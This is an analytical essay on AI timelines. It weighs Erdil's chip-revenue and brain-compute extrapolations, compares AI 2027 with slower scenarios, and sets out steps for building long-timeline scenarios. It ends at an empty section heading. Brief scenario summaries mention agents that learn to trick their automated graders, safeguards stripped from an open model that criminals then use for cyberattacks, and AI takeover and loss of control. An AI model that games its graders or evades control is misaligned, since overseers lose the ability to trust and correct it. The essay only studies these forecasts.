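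Erdil doesn't expect such fast growth to last. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion, but growth slowed about tenfold after the dotcom boom. In his preferred forecast, Nvidia's growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, so each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the last. Starting from the October figure, the first five doublings take 1, 1.4, 2.0, 2.9 and 4.1 years. Revenue then takes another 2.5 years to reach $20 trillion, in mid-2040.

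| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years from October 2026 | Date of $20 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | Early 2032 |
| 10% | 6.8 | Mid-2033 |
| 20% | 9.3 | Early 2036 |
| 30% | 13.8 | Mid-2040 |
| 40% | 22.9 | Late 2049 |

Whether the method gives a short or a long timeline therefore depends on how much growth is assumed to slow with each doubling. It gives a date before the end of 2036 if the slowdown is less than about 22%, and a later one otherwise. A 10% slowdown delays the date by only a year and a half, so Erdil's claim that the exact figure of 30% wasn't essential, because any slowdown would imply a wait of several decades, is too strong.

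The result also depends on how we apply the 30%. The wait is 11 years if the 30% reduces the yearly percentage growth, and 16 years if the slowdown is continuous rather than stepwise. Both waits still end after 2036.

### Has the slowdown started?

Growth in spending on AI chips had not slowed by October 2026. Erdil estimated that the world spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024. Nvidia's data-centre revenue exceeded that in the latest quarter alone, an annual rate more than four times as high. At Erdil's rate of slowdown, the growth rate should have fallen by about half after two doublings, and the next doubling should take around two years. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the past year.

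Erdil had also noticed that Nvidia's annualised revenue was growing linearly after early 2023, by about $20 billion a quarter. In the latest quarter it rose by $78 billion, so the linear trend, which would have implied a wait of centuries, no longer fits.

Nvidia is preparing for more growth and has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). About $203 billion of this is for the financial year that ends in January 2028. Nvidia's costs are about a quarter of its revenue, so that $203 billion could very roughly support $800 billion of sales. This would be close to another doubling, if customers buy everything Nvidia plans to make.

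Two more years of growth would still leave Nvidia's revenue far below $20 trillion, which is about a sixth of the world's current annual output. Customers could pay Nvidia that much only if AI were already producing enormous value, so the last few doublings depend on the automation that the extrapolation is supposed to predict. Erdil accepts this, since he expects explosive growth only after AI has automated much of the economy.

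In 2025 he gave a roughly 30% chance that AI would fully automate remote work within ten years, because growth might not slow. His median is now 2040, which matches the mid-2040 date in the table, although he may have changed it for other reasons.

### Chip sales are a cost

Nvidia's revenue measures how much money companies put into AI rather than how much work AI does. If AI companies buy chips because they expect customers who never come, Nvidia's sales can keep rising for years without AI replacing any workers. The buyers would eventually run out of money, and the trend would end in a crash like the dot-com bust.

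In early 2025, Erdil estimated that AI companies earned in the low tens of billions of dollars a year, while the industry had just spent about $100 billion on Nvidia chips in one year. AI revenue had grown in step with the supply of computing power since ChatGPT appeared, but revenue per chip hadn't risen, even though the models had become much more capable.

The threshold of $20 trillion might also be too high. AI would replace workers largely because it was cheaper, so companies could automate $20 trillion of work while paying much less than that for the AI, and Nvidia would receive only part of what they paid. With a 30% slowdown, lowering the threshold to $10 trillion brings the date forward to late 2035, and raising it to $40 trillion delays it to 2047.

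A direct measure of automation would avoid both problems, but the available ones change too slowly to help. Erdil mentions labour's share of the US economy, but extrapolating it would give a date a century or more away. Economic growth is another possible measure. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median date for US growth exceeding 5% a year as 2055 to 2060, at least a decade later than the date he estimated in 2025 for the automation of remote work. Two forecasters who agree on all the facts can therefore give dates a century apart if one extrapolates chip sales and the other extrapolates labour's share.

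### Moravec's paradox and the world's brains

Erdil's second estimate is of when AI will have as much computing power as all human brains. It relies on the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that computers easily do things people find hard, such as long division, but struggle with things people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room. Evolution improved our movement and perception over hundreds of millions of years, so machines have little room to do them more efficiently, but it did not make us good at long division.

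Erdil infers that AI's advantage over people will shrink as it takes on more of their work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation. In 2025 he estimated that they were less than ten times faster at tasks that require many independent steps, such as the online research that OpenAI's Deep Research does. By the time AI can do all remote work, he expects it to need at least as much computing power as the people it replaces.

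Erdil estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, about as many as one Nvidia H100 chip. At that rate, all human brains together perform almost 10²⁵. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could together perform 4 × 10²¹, about 2,000 times fewer. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, spending $10 trillion a year would provide 10²⁶ by 2045, more than ten times the human total. Erdil considers 2045 a reasonable default date for AI's work to become more important to the economy than human work.

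By Erdil's own numbers, AI would catch up earlier. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power every year, the same spending would match the computing power of all human brains by about 2038. Estimates of the brain's computing power are also uncertain. In 1999, the futurist Ray Kurzweil put it at 10¹⁶ calculations a second and predicted human-level AI for 2029, according to Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*. Using Kurzweil's figure instead of Erdil's delays the match by about seven years.

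Spending growth again matters more than any of this. The world's stock of AI chips has recently been tripling every year, and at that rate Nvidia's chips would match the computing power of all human brains around the end of 2031.

Erdil's argument also requires AI to match only the brains of people doing remote work, while they are working, rather than everybody's brain. If a billion people each do such work for 40 hours a week, fewer than 240 million of them are working at any moment on average, which lowers the target by a factor of more than 30. Computing power that triples every year would reach that lower target in 2028.

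Recent results make the assumption about efficiency less convincing, at least where AI can check its own work. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours after mathematicians had worked on it for generations, so its speed advantage there was far more than tenfold. We don't know how much computing power that took, but the cost of a given level of AI ability has been falling five- to tenfold a year. AI that first automates a job at ten times a worker's cost could therefore become cheaper than the worker within a year or two.

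Moravec's paradox applies more strongly to jobs that depend on perception, movement or dealing with people. Even in those jobs, having enough chips only makes automation affordable. Someone still has to build an AI that can do the job, and an employer has to reorganise the work around it.

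## Which long-timeline scenarios exist, and how do they compare with AI 2027?

Flat spending, a missing idea, weak self-improvement or slow adoption could each be the basis of a long-timeline scenario. Several published stories show AI advancing more slowly than in *AI 2027*, but in the best-known ones, either transformative AI still arrives before the end of 2036 or the story stops years before then.

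### How the team made AI 2027

*AI 2027* took more than a year to produce. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, and he, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen eventually worked on it full time. Romeo Dean, a student, forecast computing power and security part time, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The team wrote the whole story twice and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments and react to one another's moves. More than 100 people gave feedback.

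The story includes figures for each date. At the end of 2026, for example, the leading AI company has annual revenue of $35 billion, and AI accounts for 2.5% of American power capacity. In the footnotes, Kokotajlo and Lifland make predictions that anyone can check, such as AI agents scoring 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, in mid-2025 and 80% in early 2026. Separate supplements explain the forecasts of computing power, timelines, takeoff speed, security and the goals AI systems might have.

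The supplements support the story less than they seem to. Lifland told AXRP that the team worked out the compute forecast early and copied it into the story. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast progress would accelerate afterwards, came later. They affected the spacing of some milestones, but the team mostly used them to explain what it already thought. Showing that the timelines model is right or wrong therefore wouldn't prove the same of the story.

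In the AI 2027 scenario, AI takes one year, 2027, to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought this could happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. Even at the slowest pace, it would finish in 2031, well within a short timeline.

Sarma and colleagues consider specific timeline predictions unreliable in general, because they have no track record and depend heavily on uncertain inputs. They want independent researchers to challenge the assumptions of influential models of AI development, as researchers do in climate science. They also note that Kokotajlo moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, within a year of publishing AI 2027.

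### What should a careful scenario contain?

*AI 2027*'s strengths and weaknesses suggest six tests for other scenarios:

- It gives dated quantities, such as revenue or training compute.
- Earlier events in the story cause the later ones.
- The writers state how likely they think it is.
- People outside the team have criticised it, preferably before publication.
- Some of its predictions come due within a year or two.
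- It explains how transformative AI finally arrives.

A scenario can pass all six tests and still be wrong. The last test matters most for long timelines, because a scenario that ends in 2029 without transformative AI doesn't rule out its arrival in 2030.

Three slower scenarios are worth comparing with *AI 2027*. The first, "Plateau", is part of *The future of AI* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. The second is *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, which Dean wrote on his own after working on *AI 2027*. In the third, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments deliberately slow AI down.

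| Test | AI 2027 | Plateau | A 2032 Takeoff Story | AI 2040: Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated quantities | Many | A few, mainly training compute and one benchmark | Many, often rough guesses | Many, including growth and employment |
| Causes | Detailed throughout | Detailed until 2029 | Detailed until superintelligence, then weak | Detailed, but readers dispute the politics |
| Stated probability | None for the story, but 2027 was the most likely year | Deliberately none | None, but "very central" to Dean's expectations | 5–20% for this plan or something like it |
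| Outside criticism | Over 100 people before publication | 20 experts before publication | Mostly readers' comments | Readers' comments |
| Checkable predictions | Benchmark scores from mid-2025 | Yearly compute and benchmark estimates | Revenue from 2026, later unemployment and time horizons | Mostly conditional on an agreement |
| Arrival of transformative AI | 2027, through automated AI research | None before the story stops in 2029 | By 2033 or 2035, depending on the branch | Early to mid-2030s, under an agreement |

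### Plateau

In "Plateau", AI companies run out of good training data. They teach their agents with automatic graders instead, but the agents learn to trick the graders, and skills learned on one kind of task don't carry over to others. A trade war and a weak economy make investors cautious. In early 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt to solve these problems by scaling up, using five times as much computing power as any public model.

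CFG wrote two endings. In the first, the new model is only slightly better. FrontierAI's chief executive mentions a possible "AI winter" in an interview, AI shares crash, and many start-ups close. People keep using the AI they have, and by early 2029 it is an ordinary tool.

In the second ending, the new model works well and a competitor soon releases a similar one for anyone to download. Researchers remove its safeguards in December 2027, and criminals use it for a wave of cyberattacks. Governments ban the open release of large models. The story stops in mid-2029, while companies are selling more powerful closed models for cyber defence. Nothing in this ending would prevent transformative AI from arriving in the early 2030s.

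The first ending is a better start for a long-timeline scenario, but investors are already regaining confidence during 2028. If a crash delays transformative AI by two to four years, as estimated earlier, this crash wouldn't push its arrival past 2036 unless it was already far away. A writer extending this ending would have to cover eight more years and explain why the recovery doesn't restart rapid progress.

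CFG's method was more systematic than *AI 2027*'s. CFG began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and drafted the resulting stories year by year. CFG's 20 outside experts included Kokotajlo, Lifland and Tom Davidson.

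CFG considered giving each story a probability but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to think about all of them. It also chose stories partly for their usefulness. For example, it left out worlds with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, although it didn't consider them unlikely. We therefore can't infer how likely slow progress is from the number of CFG's stories that include it.

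CFG also discarded scenarios in which the United States and China race to develop AI that can't automate AI research, because it assumed they wouldn't race without that capability. Such scenarios would have been useful for long timelines, since governments might compete for decades over chips, robots and military uses of AI even if AI can't automate AI research. In Dean's story, both countries have national AI strategies by early 2029, four years before AI automates even the coding part of that research.

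CFG stopped updating its scenarios in April 2025, and some of "Plateau" has already turned out wrong. The scenario was about right that coding agents would be routine in software teams by mid-2026. But it also has investment drying up and progress slowing by late 2026, while the biggest spenders are still increasing their investment rapidly. A writer could still use its ideas with later dates, but would need a new explanation for the drop in investment.

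### A 2032 Takeoff Story

Dean wrote his story on three Sundays, partly to encourage other people to publish rough scenarios. It begins in January 2026, and AI progresses much more slowly than in *AI 2027*. AI fully automates coding at AI companies in January 2033, and superintelligence follows in either the summer of 2033 or June 2035.

The main cause of delay in Dean's scenario is a shortage of feedback. AI companies can cheaply train models on short tasks with clear results, but not on long, complicated jobs. In early 2030, the best models have an 80% time horizon of one working month on an extended version of METR's older tests, but only eight hours on new tests that are closer to real programming. At that point, AI makes research at AI companies only 40% faster. METR's estimate of this speedup for Anthropic in November 2026 was already well above that, so the world may be more than three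 years ahead of Dean's scenario on this measure.

Dean expects AI revenue growth to slow down, as Ege Erdil does for Nvidia. In Dean's scenario, the combined annual revenue of the top four American AI companies grows tenfold in about two and a half years, from nearly $100 billion in early 2026 to $1 trillion in late 2028. Revenue across the whole AI industry passes $10 trillion by late 2032, so the four companies alone need more than four years to grow tenfold again.

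The story could easily have become a long one if its time horizons had kept doubling at the same rate. On the more realistic tests, they double every eight months in 2030, every six months in 2031 and every month from October 2032. If they had doubled every eight months throughout, they would have reached a working year in the second half of 2035, a little over five years after reaching eight hours. The slower branch takes another 29 months to get from automated coding to superintelligence, which would then arrive around the end of 2037 or early 2038.

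Even that version might not count as a long timeline. By late 2032, AI does about half of the work that made up the economy in 2024, and unemployment in the United States is 10%. Some people would call that transformative even before superintelligence arrives.

The scenario has obvious weaknesses because Dean wrote it in three days. His summary puts unemployment at 7–8% in the early 2030s, but in the story it reaches 10%. He considers the endings weak, and he changed his mind about some details while writing. For example, he now thinks China will probably take longer than in the story to build its own advanced chipmaking machines, and he puts the story's dates for them closer to his 30th percentile than his median.

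Readers raised other objections. One thought that revenue in the trillions would be more plausible if AI gradually got better at learning on the job, instead of suddenly acquiring the ability in 2033. Another doubted that a shortage of electricity would hold the United States back, because a chip costing $20,000 needs only about $4,100 worth of solar panels and batteries to run almost continuously. A third objected to the slower branch's ending, in which the United States surrenders to China, because even a much weaker country could deter an attack with cheap, highly destructive weapons.

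The slower branch still illustrates how delay changes more than the dates. In the faster branch, an American company wins because the United States starts with more computing power. In the slower one, China has time to build hundreds of millions of robots and produce cheaper chips, so it gets superintelligence first. A writer who only moved the events of *AI 2027* to 2045 would miss changes like these.

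### AI 2040: Plan A

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group describes its scenario, *Plan A*, as a recommendation rather than a prediction, though the Axios headline makes it sound like a long-timeline scenario. In *Plan A*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't intervened.

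Kokotajlo explained the plan in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The two countries would ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. AI companies would publish how they train their models, which would help competitors catch up and outsiders spot dangerous practices.

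The plan also allows for the computing power that would build up during the agreement, which could reach ten to a hundred times the original amount. If the deal breaks down, the two countries are supposed to destroy the data centres built since it began. They would have to cooperate on this just as their agreement was failing, so this requirement may be the hardest part of the plan to enforce.

In *Plan A*, AI transforms the world long before 2040. The economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. In the mid-2030s, AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and the countries pause there. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, which would easily meet Ord's threshold of making half of all people permanently unemployable. Because transformative AI arrives early, *Plan A* is a short-timeline scenario by the definition used here, even though superintelligence arrives late.

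Unlike the other scenarios, *Plan A* includes a numerical probability, a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt it or something like it. That figure covers many possible agreements, so the chance of this particular story is much lower. Most of its predictions are also hard to check, because they apply only if governments reach the agreement.

One reader of the announcement objected that the scenario relies on unstated political assumptions. American leaders would have to believe by 2028 that superintelligence is coming and that competition with China is central to it. The reader argued that leaders who believed this might simply take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario leaves out.

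A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wanted more discussion of a world in which AI's self-improvement stalls or slows. The commenter thought the plan could probably adapt, but an agreement to slow AI down would be harder to defend politically if AI had already slowed by itself and voters were mainly asking when they would see the promised benefits.

### Who else might have written one?

Kokotajlo and colleagues invited critics to write alternatives to *AI 2027* and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes to the best ones. Even so, no long-timeline scenario has become nearly as well known as *AI 2027*.

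Governments also write scenarios, but often about the nearer future. The British government used a method similar to CFG's for its AI scenarios, which describe 2030. Another of CFG's endings, in which people lose control of AI, continues until 2032.

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, think another AI winter is plausible and list several possible causes, including a technical plateau, a credit squeeze and a public backlash. But they write, "We do not develop that alternative scenario in detail." They explain that during a long stagnation, analysts would worry less about when AGI will arrive and more about research funding and innovation in general.

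That is a reasonable limit for a report on AGI forecasting, but a stagnation could end. Someone in its eighth year would still want to know what might end it, how quickly progress could resume and whether anyone was still prepared. A long-timeline scenario could address those questions, which would be easy to neglect after years of disappointment.

### Why are long scenarios scarce?

The people who work most on AI scenarios mostly expect transformative AI soon. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote *AI 2027* because nobody had worked through an AI takeover in plausible detail. Members of the same small circle wrote or reviewed every scenario in the table. At the workshop where Dean first tried scenario writing, participants were asked to have superintelligence arrive in their median year or explain why it wouldn't exist by 2074. That instruction produces long-timeline scenarios only if people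 with long timelines take part.

People with long timelines have less reason to write scenarios. If you expect AI to spread gradually, you may care more about explaining why than about guessing what will happen in 2034. *AI as Normal Technology*, for example, is an essay about causes rather than a story with dates.

Planners also prefer alarming scenarios. Sarma and colleagues advise them to concentrate on futures that are plausible, consequential and demanding, and think that preparing for these often helps in easier ones too. This is good advice if a long timeline is just an easier version of a short one. Long timelines might also bring their own problems, as Dean's slower branch suggests, where the extra time leads to a military conflict that doesn't occur in the faster branch.

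Long scenarios are also harder to write. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered their forecasts up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the later ones, because for that period they could mostly extend existing trends. If AI speeds up research only a little, some of those trends might remain useful for longer. But the writer would still have to account for several elections and perhaps a recession or a war.

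Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few unlikely events, because a writer who always chooses the most likely next event leaves out every surprise. His example is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. Over the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 60%. Over the ten years to the end of 2036, it is 97%, and we should expect three or four. A believable long scenario therefore needs several surprises, even though any particular one will probably look arbitrary.

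The writer also has to keep transformative AI from arriving. The *AI 2027* team tried to write an ending in which the slowdown lasted more than a few months, but struggled to find realistic politics that would allow it. If a missing idea causes the delay instead, the writer doesn't need the politics but has to describe years of failed research without knowing what would have worked. Dean solves this in his faster branch by having AI invent "brain-like algorithms" that learn from 1,000 times less data, without explaining how they work.

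Researchers in other fields also write scenarios with long horizons. CFG took ideas from the Shared Socio-economic Pathways, which climate researchers use to describe how societies might develop up to 2100. The pathways combine general stories with modelled economic and social trends. Climate researchers have better-understood physics to rely on and many more people to share the work. The AI Futures Project spent most of a year on *Plan A* and isn't sure it will write another big scenario, because such projects take so much time. A rough long-timeline scenario would take far less. Dean spent only three Sundays on his, and readers then found some of the mistakes.

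## How can a long-timeline scenario be built as carefully as a short one?

A long-timeline scenario needs everything a short one does, plus an explanation for a delay of more than ten years. Its writer also has to describe how the world will have changed in ways unrelated to AI. Methods for writing short-timeline scenarios help with most of this, and planners in other fields have techniques for the rest.

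### Dean's method and the workshop prompt

Romeo Dean ended *A 2032 Takeoff Story* with tips for other writers and the prompt from the workshop where he first tried the exercise. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave participants two hours to write a story in five chronological stages, starting in the present. The stages could have different lengths, such as three months or ten years. Participants could let the story lead them away from the year they had aimed for.

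The prompt also defines a story as good enough when the writer can't think of a similarly detailed one that seems more likely. If an imaginary critic complains about unjustified assumptions, the writer asks for a change that would make the story more plausible, other than removing details. This standard is fair because every detailed story is improbable. But it depends on the writer's imagination, so someone who has only read short-timeline scenarios may accept a poor long-timeline one.

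Dean's own method begins by summarizing, in one or two words, what AI companies are currently trying to do. For *AI 2027* the words were "agents" and "coding", and for his own story they were "products" and "making money". He then extends a handful of trends by three to ten years or more, marks a few milestones on a timeline, and guesses what AI can do at each one. He likes broad trends with several years of history, especially AI revenue and training compute. Next he adds subplots, such as robots or Chinese chipmaking, and asks whether AI has fully automated coding yet. If it hasn't, he repeats the process.

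Extending today's trends usually produces a short timeline, so a long scenario needs some extra steps:

1. Write down the facts at the starting date, including those that favour a short timeline.
2. Choose causes of delay that fit together.
3. Decide which trend slows down, when and by how much.
4. Extend the other trends and check them against the slower one.
5. Set dated checkpoints, and say what would show that the story is wrong.
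6. Branch where the causes could lead to different outcomes.
7. Explain what ends the delay.
8. Ask people who disagree to attack the result.

### Start with the evidence for a short timeline

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the hardest evidence to fit into a long-timeline scenario that starts in December 2026. It estimates that progress has doubled in speed, but according to the extracts in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Test scores alone give 1.9 times the pace before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

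A writer should also start from the best existing models, including those the public can't use. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Staff who used the most capable one thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

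The writer of a long-timeline scenario needs a reason for current AI trends to slow down, or for a superhuman AI researcher to change less than most people expect. Assuming that progress stops accelerating isn't enough. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing which experiments to run, in a straight line and still got a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for automated work also gives late 2027, and extending its employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

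The evidence leaves some room for such reasons. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and progress on other work could be much slower. It saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and a writer could put one in 2028. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible interpretation. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much. Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks, and a writer should read it before settling on an opening.

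Another option is to accept these fast forecasts, which assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and have governments impose one.

### Choose causes that belong together

Each cause of delay that a writer adds to a scenario makes it less likely. If three causes are independent and each has a 30% chance of being real, the chance that all three are real is 2.7%. If the first cause instead makes each of the other two 60% likely, that chance rises to about 11%.

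In a long-timeline scenario, a single technical weakness can slow both investment and research. For example, if AI can't learn on the job, customers may get less out of it than investors expected. Investors then stop increasing their spending, which leaves researchers with less computing power for experiments.

To find contradictions, CFG checked its nine yes-or-no questions in pairs and triplets before it looked at whole stories. Nine questions form only 36 pairs, so a small team can discuss every pair. CFG also wanted its questions to be as independent as possible, so that the stories would vary. The writer of a single story should instead look for causes that lead to one another.

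The factors that CFG left out are good starting points for a long-timeline scenario. CFG set aside a global recession, a shortage of training data, a shortage of chips and a public backlash because they come too early in the chain of causes, but any of them could start a long delay.

Some events could either slow AI development or speed it up. CFG notes that a Chinese move against Taiwan could cause an economic crisis and limit computing power, but could also make an AI arms race more likely. A scenario writer who uses such a conflict to delay AI has to explain why governments don't spend enough to offset these setbacks.

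It also helps to state when transformative AI would have arrived without the delay, as the AI Futures Project does for superintelligence in *Plan A*. Readers can then judge whether the causes of the delay are strong enough to explain its length.

### How far does the trend have to bend?

Time horizons are a convenient trend to work with because forecasters have said what value they think matters. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median requirement for an automated coder was an 80% time horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours. The longest 80% time horizon on METR's chart in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes. The requirement is about 645 times as long, or 9.3 doublings. At Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling, AI would reach it in mid-2029, after a little over three years.

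If the automated coder doesn't arrive until the end of 2036, the same 9.3 doublings must take more than ten and a half years, so the doubling time must average almost 14 months.

But METR's findings make it hard to believe that the slowdown had already begun in May 2026. If it starts later, it has to be sharper. Suppose the time horizon keeps doubling every four months until the end of 2027. It reaches 95 hours by then, and only 4.4 doublings remain. Each has to take about 25 months to fill the next nine years.

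| When the slowdown starts | Time horizon by then | Doubling time needed afterwards, if an automated coder requires one year | If it requires ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 3 hours | 14 months | 10 months |
| End of 2026 | 12 hours | 16 months | 11 months |
| End of 2027 | 95 hours | 25 months | 14 months |
| End of 2028 | 760 hours | 69 months | 20 months |

The last column shows how much the results depend on the time horizon an automated coder needs. If it needs ten years, it arrives only 13 months later on the present trend, but a long-timeline scenario then requires a much milder slowdown. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues say it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They add that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will get faster. If they do, as in Dean's scenario, whatever causes the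 delay must also offset that acceleration.

The writer then has to check that the chosen cause can produce the bend. Suppose every doubling of the time horizon requires the same proportional increase in effective compute. If effective compute now grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier examples, each four-month doubling requires a 2.5-fold increase. If computing power stopped growing while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a doubling would take ten months. If algorithms slowed down too, and effective compute grew only 1.8-fold a year, it would take 18 months.

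Neither is enough if the slowdown starts at the end of 2027, because the story then needs 25 months. The timing is also a problem, since most estimates have capital becoming a limit only around 2030, while on the present trend the time horizon would pass one year in 2029. A writer who wants a shortage of capital to delay the automated coder therefore needs an early crash and probably a second cause.

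A writer may find it easier to let the automated coder arrive on time and put the delay after it, which avoids having to assume that a trend that has held for years will end. The scenario would then depend on weak self-improvement or slow adoption, which would need separate numbers.

### Extend the other trends

Dean's advice to extend trends naively works for a few years but gives absurd results over longer periods. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year to roughly $10 billion. Four more years at that rate would bring it to $100 trillion, most of the world's current annual output. A writer should therefore look for the ceiling on each trend before choosing when the trend flattens.

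The trends also have to be consistent with one another. If AI stops getting better at long tasks in 2028, its revenue will probably grow more slowly from 2029, and growth in data centre spending will then slow too. Robots might keep improving, because they learn from different data.

Converting a trend in AI revenue into effects on work and unemployment takes some guesswork. When AI companies' revenue reaches 1% of world output in Dean's story, AI is doing more than 10% of the work that made up the 2024 economy, because that work costs much less than when people did it. American unemployment has risen by only one percentage point, to 5%, because many people who lost their jobs found others. Dean states these guesses, so a reader can replace one and see what else changes.

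The writer of a longer scenario also has to settle questions that a short one can leave open. Dean has China's chipmaking machines about 13 years behind ASML's in 2027 and advancing twice as fast as ASML's did. The gap would then shrink by a year every year, so China would catch up around 2040. This hardly affects a scenario that ends in 2030, but in one that ends in 2041 it could determine which country has the most computing power when transformative AI arrives.

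### The world around AI will change too

In Forethought's essay, Toby Ord compares transformative AI arriving in 2028 with it arriving in 2035. For 2028, he expects the same American president, leading companies and main technologies as when he wrote, and he would bet on something like *AI 2027*, in which a company recklessly starts recursive self-improvement. He is much less sure what 2035 would look like. In the nine years before he wrote, large language models appeared, a pandemic struck and Russia invaded Ukraine, and he thinks the next nine could bring a similar amount of change.

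Ord adds that the people who work on AI risk may have lost influence by 2035, because the transformation they warned about hasn't happened. Governments may have stopped listening to them, which a scenario writer could easily miss by assuming that governments will be better prepared because they have had more time.

An arrival in 2041 is even harder to picture. The United States will have held four more presidential elections by then. Today's leading AI companies may be gone, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed fifteen years before 2026.

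One remedy is to write about roles instead of particular people or companies. The scenario then still works if a different company becomes "the leading company." A delay that depends on the cost of power plants could survive several changes of government, so it is more plausible over fifteen years than one that depends on a single president's opinions.

Shocks need different treatment. Testing a scenario against them takes less effort than trying to predict which ones will happen. CFG mentions RAND's *Emerging Technology Beyond 2035* as a model for testing AI's possible paths against outside events. A writer could do the same with a finished draft by inserting a war over Taiwan in 2031, then moving it to 2038, and working out whether transformative AI still arrives at about the same time. If a plausible shock moves the date by ten years, it should have its own branch.

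### Use longer steps and wider ranges

Small errors in a growth rate become large ones over time. If a writer expects AI revenue to grow by 30 to 50% a year, the high estimate is 1.5 times the low one after three years and almost nine times after fifteen. A single figure for 2041 would therefore be misleading, and a story that gave a figure for every month would be even more so.

One solution is to divide the story into uneven stages, as the workshop prompt does. A story covering the fifteen years from 2027 to 2041 could have stages of one, two, three, four and five years. The first stage could describe 2027 in some detail, while the last would cover 2037 to 2041 with a few main events. The writer can give numbers as ranges that widen with each stage.

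Another technique is backcasting, or working backwards from the end. If AI doubles the rate of technological progress in 2041, laboratories must have been using it for a while, perhaps since 2039. Before that, someone must have trained it, with enough chips and a method that works. The writer continues back to about 2033 and compares the result with the story written forwards from 2026. If researchers are stuck in the forward version but close to success in the backward one, the scenario is missing a development that would connect the two.

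A writer who works backwards from a known ending may bend every event towards it. Kokotajlo and colleagues avoided this in *AI 2027* by not aiming at a particular ending. It seems best to write the scenario forwards first and use a backward version as a check.

### Choose checkpoints that will still exist

Most tests of AI don't last long enough to serve as checkpoints. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out in 2025, AI masters new tests so quickly that nobody had yet written ones hard enough for the models of 2027, let alone 2035. Scores on one test also do little to predict scores on another. Someone in 2013 could have extended the trend in speech recognition to 2015, but that wouldn't have shown that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

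Investment, employment and the price of computing power are safer, because people will still measure them in 2035. Time horizons should also stay useful for longer than benchmark scores, since METR can add longer tasks and still express the result in hours of human work. As Second Thoughts explains, METR had to combine three sets of tests to put GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one chart.

A good checkpoint is also one where rival scenarios predict a different result. "AI revenue will grow in 2027" doesn't qualify, because people with short timelines expect the same. The most useful checkpoints directly test the cause of the delay. If a scenario depends on AI being unable to learn on the job, the writer should say what would count as learning on the job and how early it would have to appear to contradict the scenario.

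### Where to branch, and how the delay ends

Dean suggests splitting the story in two when AI automates coding, with one branch at the 30th percentile of the writer's expected takeoff speed and the other at the 70th. In a long story, the causes of delay may play out in different ways much earlier. After an investment crash, for example, investors could return within two years or stay away for ten. Three such two-way questions would produce eight endings, so a writer should branch only where the answer changes the arrival date or who controls AI.

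The arrival of transformative AI should follow from something readers have already seen in the scenario. If a lack of money caused the delay, cheaper chips can end it. If a missing idea caused it, the writer can show partial successes in earlier stages, so that the discovery builds on them. For the final stage, from an automated coder to superintelligence, Dean recommends guessing how many orders of magnitude of effective compute separate the two, and how fast AI's help with research would close the gap.

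The most useful critics are those who expect transformative AI soon. They can look for the earliest point in the story at which a well-funded company would have succeeded, and ask why it didn't. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars would try many ways around an obstacle, and the writer may have thought of only two. Critics should also follow the workshop's standard and, if they dislike an event, offer a more plausible one in as much detail. Writers should seek this criticism before publication, when they can still change the main cause.

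### An illustration: transformative AI in 2041

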